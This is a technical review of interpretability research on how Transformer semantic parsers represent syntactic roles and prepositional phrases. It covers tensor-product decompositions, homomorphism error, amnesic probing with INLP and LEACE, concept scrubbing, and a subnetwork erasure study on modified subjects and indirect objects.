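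This result shows that the information affects the output, which a probe's success does not show. When the researchers altered parts of the encoding, the output changed as the formula predicted, so the decoder must have been using those parts.

### Success without a failure to compare

Soulos and colleagues trained their network on SCAN's random split, and it got 98.47% of the test commands right. Their study therefore describes the encodings of a successful network. It doesn't explain why Lake and Baroni's networks failed when the test commands required longer action sequences. Finding that out would require decomposing a failing network in the same way and comparing the two.

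Soulos and colleagues suspect that systematic generalization needs a simpler set of roles than the one they found. In their rules, the role of *opposite* depends on whether the command contains *and* or *after*, on which side of that word *opposite* stands and, in many cases, on how the command ends. Their suspicion is plausible, since a rule tied to the details of familiar commands may give a word in a new arrangement the wrong role, or one the decoder hasn't learned to interpret. However, the network with these intricate rules was nearly perfect on its own test, so intricacy alone doesn't distinguish networks that succeed from those that fail.

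In the burning cake example, a decomposition could distinguish some explanations that accuracy alone cannot. If *table* had the same role before the verb as it has in *Noah saw the cake on the table*, the encoder's treatment of modifiers would carry over to the new position, and the fault would probably lie in the decoder. If *table* had the role that plain subjects have in training, the attraction error would already be present in the encoder. If it had a role that never occurs in the training sentences, the encoder would have separate codes for the two positions, a possibility the COGS probes could not confirm or exclude.

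This test won't work on BART with ROLE as it stands, because ROLE needs a single vector for each sentence and a Transformer's encoder produces one for every word. Soulos and colleagues mention a workaround by Jawahar and others, who applied ROLE's predecessor to the vector of the marker that BERT places at the start of its input. Roles based on position in a tree fitted that vector better than roles based on counting from the left or the right. But a parser's decoder reads all the word vectors, so a formula for a single vector would leave out most of what the decoder uses.

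The method has also been less informative outside artificial commands. Soulos and colleagues applied it to four older models that encode English sentences as single vectors. ROLE fitted three of them better than any hand-made scheme, but the margin over a bag of words was often small. For InferSent, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the squared error was 0.000405 with learned roles and 0.000434 with a bag of words. For Skip-thought, which learns from neighbouring sentences in books, the bag of words fitted slightly better. Soulos and colleagues found no evidence of compositional structure in these vectors, and noted that a bag of words is enough to do well on tasks like InferSent's.

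### Measuring how closely a model composes

A tensor product specifies exactly how the parts combine. A looser test asks only whether some fixed operation produces the representation of a phrase from the representations of its parts. This is Montague's pair of matching rules again, with the model's vectors in the place of meanings. Mathematicians call such a correspondence a homomorphism, and An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, measure how far a model departs from one. If Φ(e) is the representation of an expression e at some layer, their homomorphism error is:

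```
HE  =  average distance between  Φ(e₁ ∘ e₂)  and  Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂)
```

Here e₁ ∘ e₂ is the combined expression, and ⋆ is an operation that the researchers fit to the model's vectors. They try a linear map, a bilinear map and a small neural network, and average the three errors. The measure has one version for modifiers such as *twice* and another for sequences joined by a word such as *then*.

An and Du trained small Transformers on commands like those in SCAN. Most of the models saw commands with at most two actions, such as *walk* or *jump*, and all of them had to carry out commands with five to twelve. Three experiments varied one condition at a time, with five random seeds for each setting:

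| What varied | Accuracy on longer commands | Modifier error |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers, from 1 to 10 | Little change, about 40–60% depending on test length | Little change |
| Actions per training command, one against two or more | 35–47% against 40–60% | 0.015–0.018 against 0.005–0.007 |
| Meaningless words inserted in training commands, from 0 to 15 | Fell from about 47% to 42% | Rose from about 0.002 to 0.012 |

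In the last experiment, a curve fitted to the modifier error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy between noise levels. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because accuracy varied by only about five points and the inserted words could have raised the error and lowered the accuracy independently. The error for sequences hardly changed as accuracy fell, even though the test commands were long sequences.

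To find out whether the error matters in itself, An and Du added it to the training objective:

```
loss  =  prediction loss  +  λ × average modifier error at layers 2 and 4
```

The constant λ sets how strongly training penalizes the error. Models trained with the penalty had much lower modifier error (p = 0.00011) than models with the same seeds and noise but no penalty. They also had lower sequence error (p = 0.001), which the penalty did not target. Accuracy on longer commands improved too (p = 0.023), though An and Du call the gain modest. They conclude that a more compositional representation caused better generalization.

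The way they define the combined representation weakens this conclusion. For *jump twice*, the target vector in the penalty is the average of the vectors for the two words, and the operation receives both of those vectors as its input. It can therefore be perfect without any composition having taken place in the model:

```
target:       Φ(jump twice)        =  ½ Φ(jump) + ½ Φ(twice)
operation:    Φ(jump) ⋆ Φ(twice)   =  ½ Φ(jump) + ½ Φ(twice)        error = 0
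```

An untrained model would allow the same solution, so any error that remains reflects how well the researchers fitted the operation. The error also depends on the scale of the vectors, because halving every vector divides a squared error by four. The penalty may have helped for such a reason, or because an extra constraint made training on noisy commands more stable. Comparing it with another penalty of equal strength would help distinguish these explanations, but An and Du compared their models only with unpenalized ones.

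They have not yet applied the measure to COGS but name this as a next step. A useful version would take the phrase's vector from the model instead of averaging its parts. Researchers could fit the operation for attaching *on the table* to *the cake* using only phrases in object position, then measure its error in subject position. A sharp rise in error would mean the encoder combines the two phrases differently in the new position. The operation would still need to pass the checks that apply to probes, since it too might fail to generalize for reasons unrelated to the encoder.

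### Who did what to whom

The overall organisation of a representation also determines which sentences have similar vectors. Denning and colleagues, whose classifiers could barely recover roles from sentence vectors in new constructions, used similarity to find out how much weight language models give to roles compared with syntax. They wrote 94 sentences such as *The lawyer saved the author* and compared each with four variants:

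| Variant | Who saved whom | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| *The attorney rescued the writer* | Same | Same |
| *The author was saved by the lawyer* | Same | Passive |
| *The author saved the lawyer* | Reversed | Same |
| *The attorney was rescued by the writer* | Reversed | Passive |

In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon (an 8-billion-parameter model), the original sentence was closer to *The author saved the lawyer* than to *The author was saved by the lawyer*. About 120 people who rated the same kinds of pairs judged the passive version to be closer. Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax shapes the models' representations more than roles do.

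Word overlap could explain part of this result. *The author saved the lawyer* contains the same words as the original, while the passive adds *was* and *by*. A bag of words, which has no syntax, would also rank the reversed sentence as closer. The second experiment, which uses 12 constructions for sentences about giving, is better controlled because every sentence has a counterpart with the same words but the two people exchanged. A sentence compared with both therefore has the same word overlap with each.

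Under these conditions, the models' representations were mostly no longer closer for sentences with reversed roles, but they were not consistently closer for sentences with the same roles either. When two constructions differed in one respect, such as active or passive voice, sentences with the same roles were more similar in GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, but not reliably so in BERT. When the constructions differed in two or three respects, roles made no reliable difference in BERT, Llama 2 or Persimmon, and sentences with reversed roles were again more similar in GPT-2. People still rated sentences with the same roles as more similar in all these cases.

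A representation can encode roles even if a similarity score is not very sensitive to them. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The matrices for *John loves Mary* and *Mary loves John* encode the roles perfectly, yet their cosine similarity is 10/15, or about 0.67. If the representations also held a large component that the two sentences share, such as their topic or tense, the similarity would be close to 1 and the agent would be just as easy to recover. Similarity measures how much of a representation depends on roles, but a decoder may need only a small part of the representation to recover them.

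The attention heads gave clearer results. In the BERT head that tracked roles best, the fifth in layer 11, verbs and the noun for the thing given attended more to the agent than to the patient (in these sentences, the person who receives something). Patients also attended to agents more than agents attended to patients. This held for most of the 12 constructions, wherever the two people appeared in the sentence. A classifier that used this head's attention weights was 80.1% accurate when the constructions differed in none of the listed respects and 78.4% accurate when they differed in three. In GPT-2's best layer, accuracy on the same comparison fell from 63.8% to 54.2%.

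Denning and colleagues did not switch this head off or alter it, so its effect on BERT's predictions is unknown. In a semantic parser, a head that correctly linked *burned* to *cake* would help only if the encoder's final vectors contained information about the link that the decoder had learned to use.

### Whether an organised representation is enough

Moisio and colleagues describe compositional representations as necessary but not sufficient for compositional behaviour. They cite several studies that found some compositional representations in Transformers, including Murty and colleagues' work on tree projections. They cite three other studies for the claim that such representations are not sufficient, and these support it to different degrees.

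The closest match, *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning* (Xu, Niethammer and Raffel, 2022), studies images instead of language. Xu et al. trained several kinds of model on unlabelled pictures of objects that varied in properties such as shape, size and position. They then froze each model, trained a linear classifier or regression on a few hundred labelled examples to predict these properties from the model's representations, and tested it on new combinations of properties. Some of the models had a setting that encourages disentanglement, in which each number in the representation encodes one property. Raising this setting tended to improve scores on standard disentanglement measures, but made generalization worse.

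Xu and colleagues also trained models that describe an image in an invented language, as a sequence of discrete symbols. These models generalized better than the disentangled ones, but a common measure of such a language's compositionality did not correlate strongly with generalization either. Linear classifiers did badly on the symbols themselves and well on the vectors that a recurrent layer computed from them, so the symbols contained the needed information, but not in a form that a linear classifier could use for new combinations.

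These results count against the measures more than against compositional representations. Xu and colleagues warn that each measure captures only the type of compositionality its designers had in mind. The choice of measure matters, because *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) found that an invented language was very likely to generalize if it was positionally disentangled, meaning roughly that each place in a message stands for one property of the input. In that study, a high score on the measure that later failed in Xu and colleagues' experiments did not reliably mean that a language would generalize.

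In *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?*, Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues (2024) studied Transformers that had to infer a task from examples in their input, where each task combined a few familiar components. The models were expressive enough to handle new combinations, but they succeeded only with a bottleneck that forced them to infer the task in a separate step. This shows that a model may not learn a solution even if it can represent it. It also suggests that organising the computation in the right way helps, so the result is weak evidence that compositional representations are insufficient.

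The last of the three papers, *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025), points in the other direction. It trained simple feedforward networks on tasks that each combined up to three of 16 modules, and tested them on held-out combinations. Large enough networks trained on enough varied tasks generalized almost perfectly. A linear decoder could then read the components of a new task from a hidden layer, even when the input described the task only through examples and the decoder could not read the components from it directly. In that case, the decoder's R² was −0.23 on the input, worse than always guessing the average, and 0.90 on the hidden layer, while the network's own R² on new tasks was 0.97.

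This is evidence that an organised representation accompanies success. Showing that such a representation is not enough for success would require a network that has one and still fails. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* found a similar association in vision models. When training covered more combinations of concepts, the models learned to represent each combination as a sum of its concepts' representations, much as a tensor product representation is a sum of products. The diversity of the data mattered, not just its amount, which fits Moisio and colleagues' results on COGS.

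Whether a model needs a compositional representation to generalize depends on what counts as one. It does not need trees, since a flat set of rules can solve COGS without them, but it must at least distinguish a noun such as "cake" from the noun that modifies it. Such a representation is not sufficient, because a decoder that has learned to pick the noun nearest the verb will still make attraction errors, however well the encoder binds words to roles.

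## Testing use by erasing syntactic information

A decoder that always takes the noun nearest the verb doesn't use information about which nouns are inside prepositional phrases, even if a probe can find this information in the encoder's vectors. Removing it wouldn't change that decoder's output, but would cause mistakes in a decoder that relied on it. Concept erasure tests for this reliance by altering representations so that a chosen kind of classifier can no longer predict a property from them. Studies that intervene on a model are still fairly rare, making up only 19% of the syntax studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed.

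### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this test to BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They took the vector that BERT's last layer computes for a word, removed a property such as the word's part of speech, and had BERT's output layer predict the word from what was left. Without erasure, accuracy is high (94%) because BERT has read the word itself.

To remove the property they used iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. For a property with two values, it works like this:

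1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property. It computes w · x for each vector x and decides by the sign of the result.
2. Project every vector onto the classifier's null space, which contains all the vectors with w · x = 0. The new vector is x − (w · x / ‖w‖²) w.
3. Train another classifier on the projected vectors. It can often still predict the property, because several directions may each carry part of the information.
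4. Repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

Each round removes one dimension, or up to one per class if the property has more than two values. Erasing BERT's information about 41 dependency labels required removing 738 of its 768 dimensions. Losing that many dimensions could ruin any prediction, so Elazar and colleagues also removed equal numbers of random directions for comparison.

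| Property | Dimensions removed | Accuracy after erasure (%) | Accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Parts of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Erasing the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's prediction accuracy by 28 points more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that the output layer used something in the erased directions. The result for dependency labels is much weaker evidence, since random removal did almost as much damage. Erasing phrase boundaries did not lower prediction accuracy, although probes had found them with 83–85% accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of erasure.

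As a further control, Elazar and colleagues attached the correct label to each erased vector and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for dependency labels, so erasing the dependency labels had also removed other information.

The pattern of errors can also show what a property contributes. When BERT had to guess hidden words from their context, erasing part-of-speech information reduced its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences it replaced *and* with *rotate* and *of* with *say*.

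### LEACE

Removing 264 dimensions to erase 12 labels is crude. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out the smallest change that is enough. They proved that these three conditions are equivalent:

- No linear classifier can predict the property better than a constant guess.
- The average vector is the same for every class.
- Every dimension of the vectors has zero covariance with every label.

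It is therefore enough to make the class averages equal. For any convex loss, such as the cross-entropy loss used to train most classifiers, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss on that class's average vector. If all the classes have the same average, the classifier can't achieve a lower average loss than it would by giving the same prediction for every example. This guarantee covers average loss, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score may still rank examples better than chance.

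LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal with this formula:

```
r(x)  =  x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X]),        W = (Σ_XX^½)⁺
```

Σ_XX is the covariance matrix of the vectors, and ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, which acts as an inverse where one exists. W "whitens" the vectors, making all directions uncorrelated and equal in variance. P projects onto the column space of WΣ_XZ, where Σ_XZ contains the covariances between the vectors and the labels. LEACE centres and whitens a vector, picks out the part that covaries with the labels, reverses the whitening and subtracts the result from the original vector.

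Suppose that the vector for a noun has two centred features, x₁ and x₂, and that only x₁ covaries with being inside a prepositional phrase:

```
Σ_XX  =  [1    0.5]          s  =  Σ_XZ  =  [1]
         [0.5  1  ]                         [0]
```

Only the direction of s matters, because its length cancels out. With a single label, the formula simplifies:

```
r(x)  =  x − s (sᵀ Σ_XX⁻¹ x) / (sᵀ Σ_XX⁻¹ s)
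      =  (x₁, x₂) − (x₁ − 0.5·x₂) (1, 0)
      =  (0.5·x₂, x₂)
```

A plain projection would set x₁ to zero and give (0, x₂). Both results depend only on x₂, which does not covary with the label, so both remove the linear signal. LEACE changes the vectors less:

```
LEACE:              E[(x₁ − 0.5·x₂)²]  =  1 − 0.5 + 0.25  =  0.75
plain projection:   E[x₁²]             =  1
```

The difference arises because LEACE replaces x₁ with its best linear estimate from x₂, which preserves some of what x₁ shared with x₂.

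INLP can do much worse on the same data. A least-squares classifier would choose w = (1, −0.5), because subtracting half of x₂ cancels some of the noise in x₁. After projection, the vectors lie on the line through (1, 2), and their covariance with the label is still nonzero, at (0.2, 0.4). A second round removes that line too, reducing every vector to zero and bringing the mean squared change to 2.

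The same contrast appears in BERT. Belrose and colleagues found that 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some linear information about 18 parts of speech, while LEACE erased all of it by removing 17 dimensions. The apparent location of the effect also depended on the method, with INLP doing the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the original experiment with both methods:

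| Word prediction accuracy (%) | Dependency labels | Parts of speech, 45 classes | Parts of speech, 12 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Random removal, as many directions as INLP | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| Random removal, as many directions as LEACE | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

In this replication, INLP did less damage than random removal for two of the three properties, so it provided no evidence that BERT used those two. LEACE did more damage than random removal for all three. Returning the correct dependency labels raised accuracy to 96.6% after LEACE and 87.1% after INLP. BERT's output layer seems to use dependency information, but losing it lowers accuracy by about 7 points, not the 87 that the original experiment suggested. Mean projection, a simpler method that removes the directions between class averages,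 gave results similar to LEACE's.

### Scrubbing every layer

Erasing a property at one layer leaves it intact in the layers before, and later layers may compute it again. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE throughout the model:

1. Collect the vectors that enter the first layer and fit LEACE to them.
2. Erase the property from these vectors and pass the results through the layer.
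3. Fit a new LEACE transformation to the vectors that come out, and erase the property again.
4. Continue to the last layer.

The order matters because each erasure changes the input to every later layer. If the transformations were fitted separately to the intact model, they could fail to remove some of the property when applied together.

Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from two families of language models and measured how many bits the models needed to predict each byte of text. For LLaMA 7B, the number rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older method that ignores correlations between features raised it to 3.24 and would have exaggerated the model's dependence on parts of speech.

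LEACE may also exaggerate how much a model relies on the erased information. The loss of Pythia 6.9B, a model from the other family, rose from 0.64 bits to 3.57, although a predictor that uses only token frequencies would score 2.66. Losing parts of speech should not make a model worse than that, so scrubbing must have disrupted something else. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on narrower concepts, and *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2025) applied the method to prepositional phrases.

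### Information that survives erasure

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, but the layers that process the erased vectors are not linear. In the earlier example that no linear probe can solve, a noun is inside a prepositional phrase when two features are equal. If all four combinations of 1 and −1 are equally common, both classes have the average (0, 0), so LEACE would leave every vector unchanged.

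Nonlinear traces remain in practice too. After Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove gender bias from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

Nonlinear erasure is possible but harder to verify. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) prevented one type of nonlinear classifier from recovering gender, but other types still could. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), small neural networks performed at chance on one set of erased vectors, while a different classifier scored about 80%. After the vectors were processed further, the networks did about as well as that classifier. The information had still been present when they failed, but the networks were hard to train. Testing several kinds of classifier reduces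 the risk of mistaking such a failure for erasure but cannot eliminate it.

An eraser can also fail to remove information from sentences unlike those used to fit it. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) compared five ways of locating a concept in speech representations. LEACE performed best overall but generalized poorly to unseen data, and the same problem appeared with a fine-tuned BERT.

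For COGS, this means an eraser fitted only to modified objects might leave the mark on modified subjects untouched, if the encoder represents it differently there. Fitting the eraser to both positions together can also fail, because a mark that pointed in opposite directions before and after the verb could cancel in the overall average, leaving nothing for LEACE to remove. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a similar case in which a classifier cannot predict gender across a whole dataset but can among nurses. Researchers should therefore probe the erased vectors separately for subjects and objects.

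### Damage to other information

Erasing a property can also remove whatever correlates with it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, tested this on classifiers that could not have learned to use the property because it never varied in their training data. Erasing the property with INLP should therefore have left their accuracy unchanged.

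One of these classifiers predicted whether a sentence contradicts another, and the property to erase was the presence of negation words such as *never*. When the data given to INLP contained any correlation between negation and contradiction, erasure eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation. Kumar and colleagues also proved that INLP's probes can use features of the main task even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy, because using both can separate the classes by a wider margin. They recommend testing any erasure method on a model known not to use the property.

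LEACE erases a property without training probes, by making the class averages equal. This also removes average differences in correlated properties. Because *table* occurs only after prepositions in COGS, erasing "inside a prepositional phrase" would also make *table* and *cake* harder to distinguish. A parser might then write the wrong noun because the erasure removed information about word identity rather than structure. Using the same nouns inside and outside prepositional phrases would avoid this.

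*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) modifies LEACE so that erasing a property keeps the covariance between the vectors and the correct answers for the task. This can't work if the property and the answers covary with the vectors in the same direction, because the method would have to both remove and keep that direction.

Removing an equal number of random directions is a useful control for general damage, but it can change the vectors too little, because random directions often contain less of the vectors' variance than the directions that encode a property. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore matches the energy of the random erasure, roughly the size of the change, to that of the real one. It also checks whether erasing a concept from BERT affects related tasks more than unrelated ones, and 8 of its 11 checks succeeded. For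 a semantic parser, a natural unrelated task is parsing sentences without prepositional phrases, which the parser should still do correctly after the erasure.

### Unnatural states and repairs

Erasure can also produce states that no sentence would. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of grammatical number, which can be changed in an English noun, as from *boy* to *boys*, but not removed. Likewise, a noun is either inside or outside a prepositional phrase, so a vector neutral between the two may be unlike anything the decoder has received. For similar reasons, *LIBERTy* (2026) applies LEACE only to properties that can be absent, such as a symptom of a disease.

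Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three other common kinds of intervention often moved a model's states outside their natural range. This is harmless if the change doesn't affect later computation. For example, if a weight matrix W maps a change v to zero, then adding v to the original state h has no effect, since W(h + v) = Wh. It is a problem when the altered state activates parts of the network that are inactive on real sentences, because errors could then come from those parts. A basic check is to measure whether altered states are further from natural ones than natural ones are from each other.

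Later layers can hide the effect of an erasure by rebuilding the erased information. When Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech at one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. Erasure at the other layers led to losses of 17 to 46 points. Such recovery is expected, since attention still gives later layers access to the surrounding words, and *on the* is a strong clue that a noun comes next.

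In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed a related effect in a language model, where another layer partly made up for the loss of an attention layer they had disabled. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such repair in several models, but it was imperfect and noisy. Some of what looks like repair may not be repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) holds that the size of each deletion has to be measured, since deleting a component can push a state far outside its natural range. Concept scrubbing erases the property at every layer to limit the model's ability to rebuild it, and probing the later layers shows whether this worked.

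### Measuring how well an intervention works

Canby and colleagues turned two of these concerns into scores. Completeness measures how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity measures how well it preserves another property. Both use separately trained probes that give each value of a property a probability. If the property has k values, the scores for erasure are:

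```
completeness  =  1 − k/(k − 1) · δ(probe's prediction after erasure, equal probabilities)
selectivity   =  1 − (1/m) · δ(other property after erasure, other property before)
```

Here δ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and m is the largest possible distance. If a probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 after number is erased, the distance from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.4 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores.

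Their test resembles the attraction problem in COGS. BERT had to fill in the verb in sentences like *The boy with the keys … the door*. The target property was the number of the subject, *boy*, and the property to preserve was the number of *keys*, the noun just before the verb.

| Method, at BERT's last layer | Effect on the subject's number | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
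| INLP | Removes it | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes it | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| FGSM | Reverses it | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AlterRep | Reverses it | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

AlterRep uses the same linear classifiers as INLP but moves each vector across their boundaries instead of onto them. BERT normally preferred the correct verb form in 98.6% of sentences, and AlterRep reduced this almost to zero in most settings. This is strong evidence that BERT's choice of verb form depends on the information AlterRep changed. However, no method was reliable at every layer. FGSM, which uses a nonlinear probe, and two similar methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in the last three.

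The low completeness of INLP and RLACE may partly reflect how the probes behave. Nobody can train a probe on nouns without number, so a probe may give confident but meaningless answers when it receives such a noun. Canby and colleagues consider this an inherent problem with erasure. They did not test LEACE, which removes linear information more thoroughly than INLP but produces the same kind of neutral state.

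### When accuracy falls, stays the same or rises

The model probably depends on the property, or on something closely tied to it, if erasing the property lowers accuracy more than random removal of a similar size does, unrelated tasks are unaffected, and supplying the correct labels restores accuracy. The type of error can provide further evidence. If a parser uses a mark for nouns inside prepositional phrases, erasing the mark should cause attraction errors on familiar sentences. In *Isabella forwarded a box on a tree to Emma*, for example, the parser might treat the tree as the thing forwarded. If it also misspells predicates or drops brackets, that would suggest the erasure has damaged the parser more generally.

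Unchanged accuracy after erasure is harder to interpret. The parser may not use the property, or it may be using a nonlinear trace that erasure missed, rebuilding the information, or reaching the same answer another way. If a parser already scores zero on modified subjects, its accuracy there cannot fall. Researchers can instead test it on modified objects, which it handles well, or look for changes in its errors on modified subjects.

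Accuracy can also rise, as it did by 0.2 to 0.3 points when Elazar and colleagues erased phrase boundaries. That gain is tiny, but a larger one would suggest that the erased information had contributed to wrong answers. For instance, if a parser began to handle modified subjects after researchers erased information about whether a noun comes before or after the verb, its earlier failure would probably have involved treating the two positions differently.

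## An erasure study of prepositional phrases in new positions

Kumon and Yanaka observed roughly this kind of gain in 2025, when erasing information about modified direct objects from a small semantic parser considerably raised its accuracy on modified subjects. The parser was a subnetwork, the part of a trained Transformer left after they switched off about 40% of its weights. The meaning of the gain therefore depends on how they chose which weights to switch off as well as how they erased the information.

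### Modifiers on indirect objects and subjects

Kumon and Yanaka trained Transformers from scratch to keep the tested structures out of the training data. The models had three encoder layers, three decoder layers and four attention heads. Some learned to write logical forms and others learned to translate English into Japanese, which helps separate results about syntax from results specific to one output format.

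For each task there were 80,000 training examples, in which prepositional phrases modify only direct objects, as in *The child gave the pen on the table to Liam*. Two generalization sets of 30,000 examples put the phrase somewhere new:

- On an indirect object, which names the recipient: *The friend gave the girl in the room a hat.*
- On a subject: *The friend in the room broke a cup.*

Subjects are the harder case because no training sentence has a modifier near its start. ReCOGS adds sentences with fronted modifiers, but Kumon and Yanaka did not, because they wanted to keep the two cases comparable. They scored outputs by exact match and averaged the scores over three training runs.

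### Choosing which weights to keep

They find subnetworks with subnetwork probing, a method from *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021). The method freezes the model's weights and learns a mask that sets some of them to zero.

A mask of zeros and ones changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot adjust it directly. The method gets around this with a random mask value Z between 0 and 1 for each weight, controlled by an adjustable number θ:

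```
U  =  random number between 0 and 1
S  =  σ( (log(U / (1 − U)) + θ) / β )
Z  =  min(1, max(0, 1.2·S − 0.1))
```

Here σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The last line stretches S slightly beyond that range and clips it, so that Z can be exactly 0 or 1. With U = 0.5, the logarithm is zero. A θ of 3β then gives S = 0.95 and Z = 1, which keeps the weight, while a θ of −3β gives S = 0.05 and Z = 0, which removes it. Training adjusts every θ to minimize this sum:

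```
loss of the masked model on the task  +  λ × expected share of weights kept
```

The second term is a sparsity penalty, and a larger λ removes more weights. After training, a threshold turns each mask value into 0 or 1.

Deleting weights can improve a model if they support a bad habit. Suppose that a parser scores each noun as a candidate for the verb's role, with 1 point for being nearest to the verb and 0.5 for being outside a prepositional phrase:

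```
The cake on the table burned        cake    table
whole model                         0.5     1.0      the table burns
first weight set to zero            0.5     0.0      the cake burns
```

The whole model and the subnetwork both choose the cake on *The cake burned*. They would perform equally well on ordinary sentences and differ only on sentences with modified subjects.

Kumon and Yanaka split each generalization set into two parts. For each task and position, they trained a separate mask on one part and measured accuracy on the other.

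| Exact-match accuracy (%) | Ordinary test sentences | Modified indirect objects | Modified subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic parsing, whole model | 99.8 | 55.3 | 0.1 |
| Semantic parsing, subnetwork for indirect objects | 94.3 | 91.2 | – |
| Semantic parsing, subnetwork for subjects | 98.3 | – | 12.4 |
| Translation, whole model | 99.9 | 47.0 | 0.0 |
| Translation, subnetwork for indirect objects | 99.8 | 91.4 | – |
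| Translation, subnetwork for subjects | 96.5 | – | 57.0 |

Both subnetworks for indirect objects scored above 90%. The subnetworks for subjects scored lower, and their scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 7.4 points for parsing and 18.8 for translation. The logical forms, which largely follow COGS, contain variable numbers that Japanese sentences don't have. This difference could explain part of the gap between 12.4% and 57.0%.

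The 55.3% for indirect objects may be an average of two very different scores. Kumon and Yanaka say that the modified noun comes before the direct object in some of the sentences, so in others it presumably comes after, as in *gave a hat to the girl in the room*. On SLOG, T5 parsed almost all sentences where the modified noun came after the direct object, but fewer than one in ten where it came before. A parser that handled only one order would score about 50% on an even mixture, but Kumon and Yanaka do not report the two orders separately.

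The subnetworks are also fairly large. In semantic parsing, the one for indirect objects kept between 50% and 64% of the weights in each layer, and the one for subjects kept between 54% and 67%. In most cases the share was higher in the decoder than in the encoder and increased with depth. The computation is therefore difficult to localize to a small part of the network.

### Erasing constituency and dependency

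Kumon and Yanaka then applied concept scrubbing, which uses LEACE to erase a property at every layer in turn. They erased two kinds of syntactic information, constituency and dependency. The constituency labels mark the words where phrases begin and end, and the dependency labels give each word's grammatical relation, such as subject or object.

They also erased narrower concepts, whose labels mark only words involved in a particular kind of modification. In *The friend gave the girl in the room a hat*, the narrow constituency labels mark the boundaries of *in the room* and *the girl in the room*, but not of *the girl*. All other words count as unmarked. Similar labels cover modified direct objects and modified subjects.

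Erasing all constituency information reduced the accuracy of every subnetwork to almost zero in both tasks. Erasing all dependency information did the same in semantic parsing but not in translation. The full models also did much worse on indirect objects after either erasure. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the models need syntactic information to get the new sentences right.

The narrow erasure of constituency information for modified indirect objects lowered the accuracy of the subnetwork for indirect objects, but much less than the full erasure did. Erasing the corresponding dependency information had an even smaller effect. If the subnetwork built its answer only from the structure of the sentence, the constituency erasure should have reduced its accuracy to zero. Kumon and Yanaka infer that the subnetwork combines a syntactic solution with a non-compositional one, meaning one that does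 not use these syntactic features.

They also report that accuracy fell less in semantic parsing than in translation, and conclude that the parsers relied more on syntax. This reasoning seems to contain a slip, because a smaller fall should mean that less of the accuracy depended on the erased information. Either the description or the conclusion must be the wrong way round.

The results differed for sentences with modified subjects. Erasing the constituency of those subjects lowered accuracy almost as much as erasing all constituency did, which suggests that the few correct parses depended on the subject's structure. Erasing the constituency of modified direct objects raised accuracy, especially in semantic parsing. Kumon and Yanaka attribute this increase to overfitting, because the network had associated modification so strongly with direct objects that the association interfered when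 a subject had a modifier. They add that the subnetwork must be able to use information about modifiers in either position, since a network that could attach modifiers only to direct objects would not improve after this erasure.

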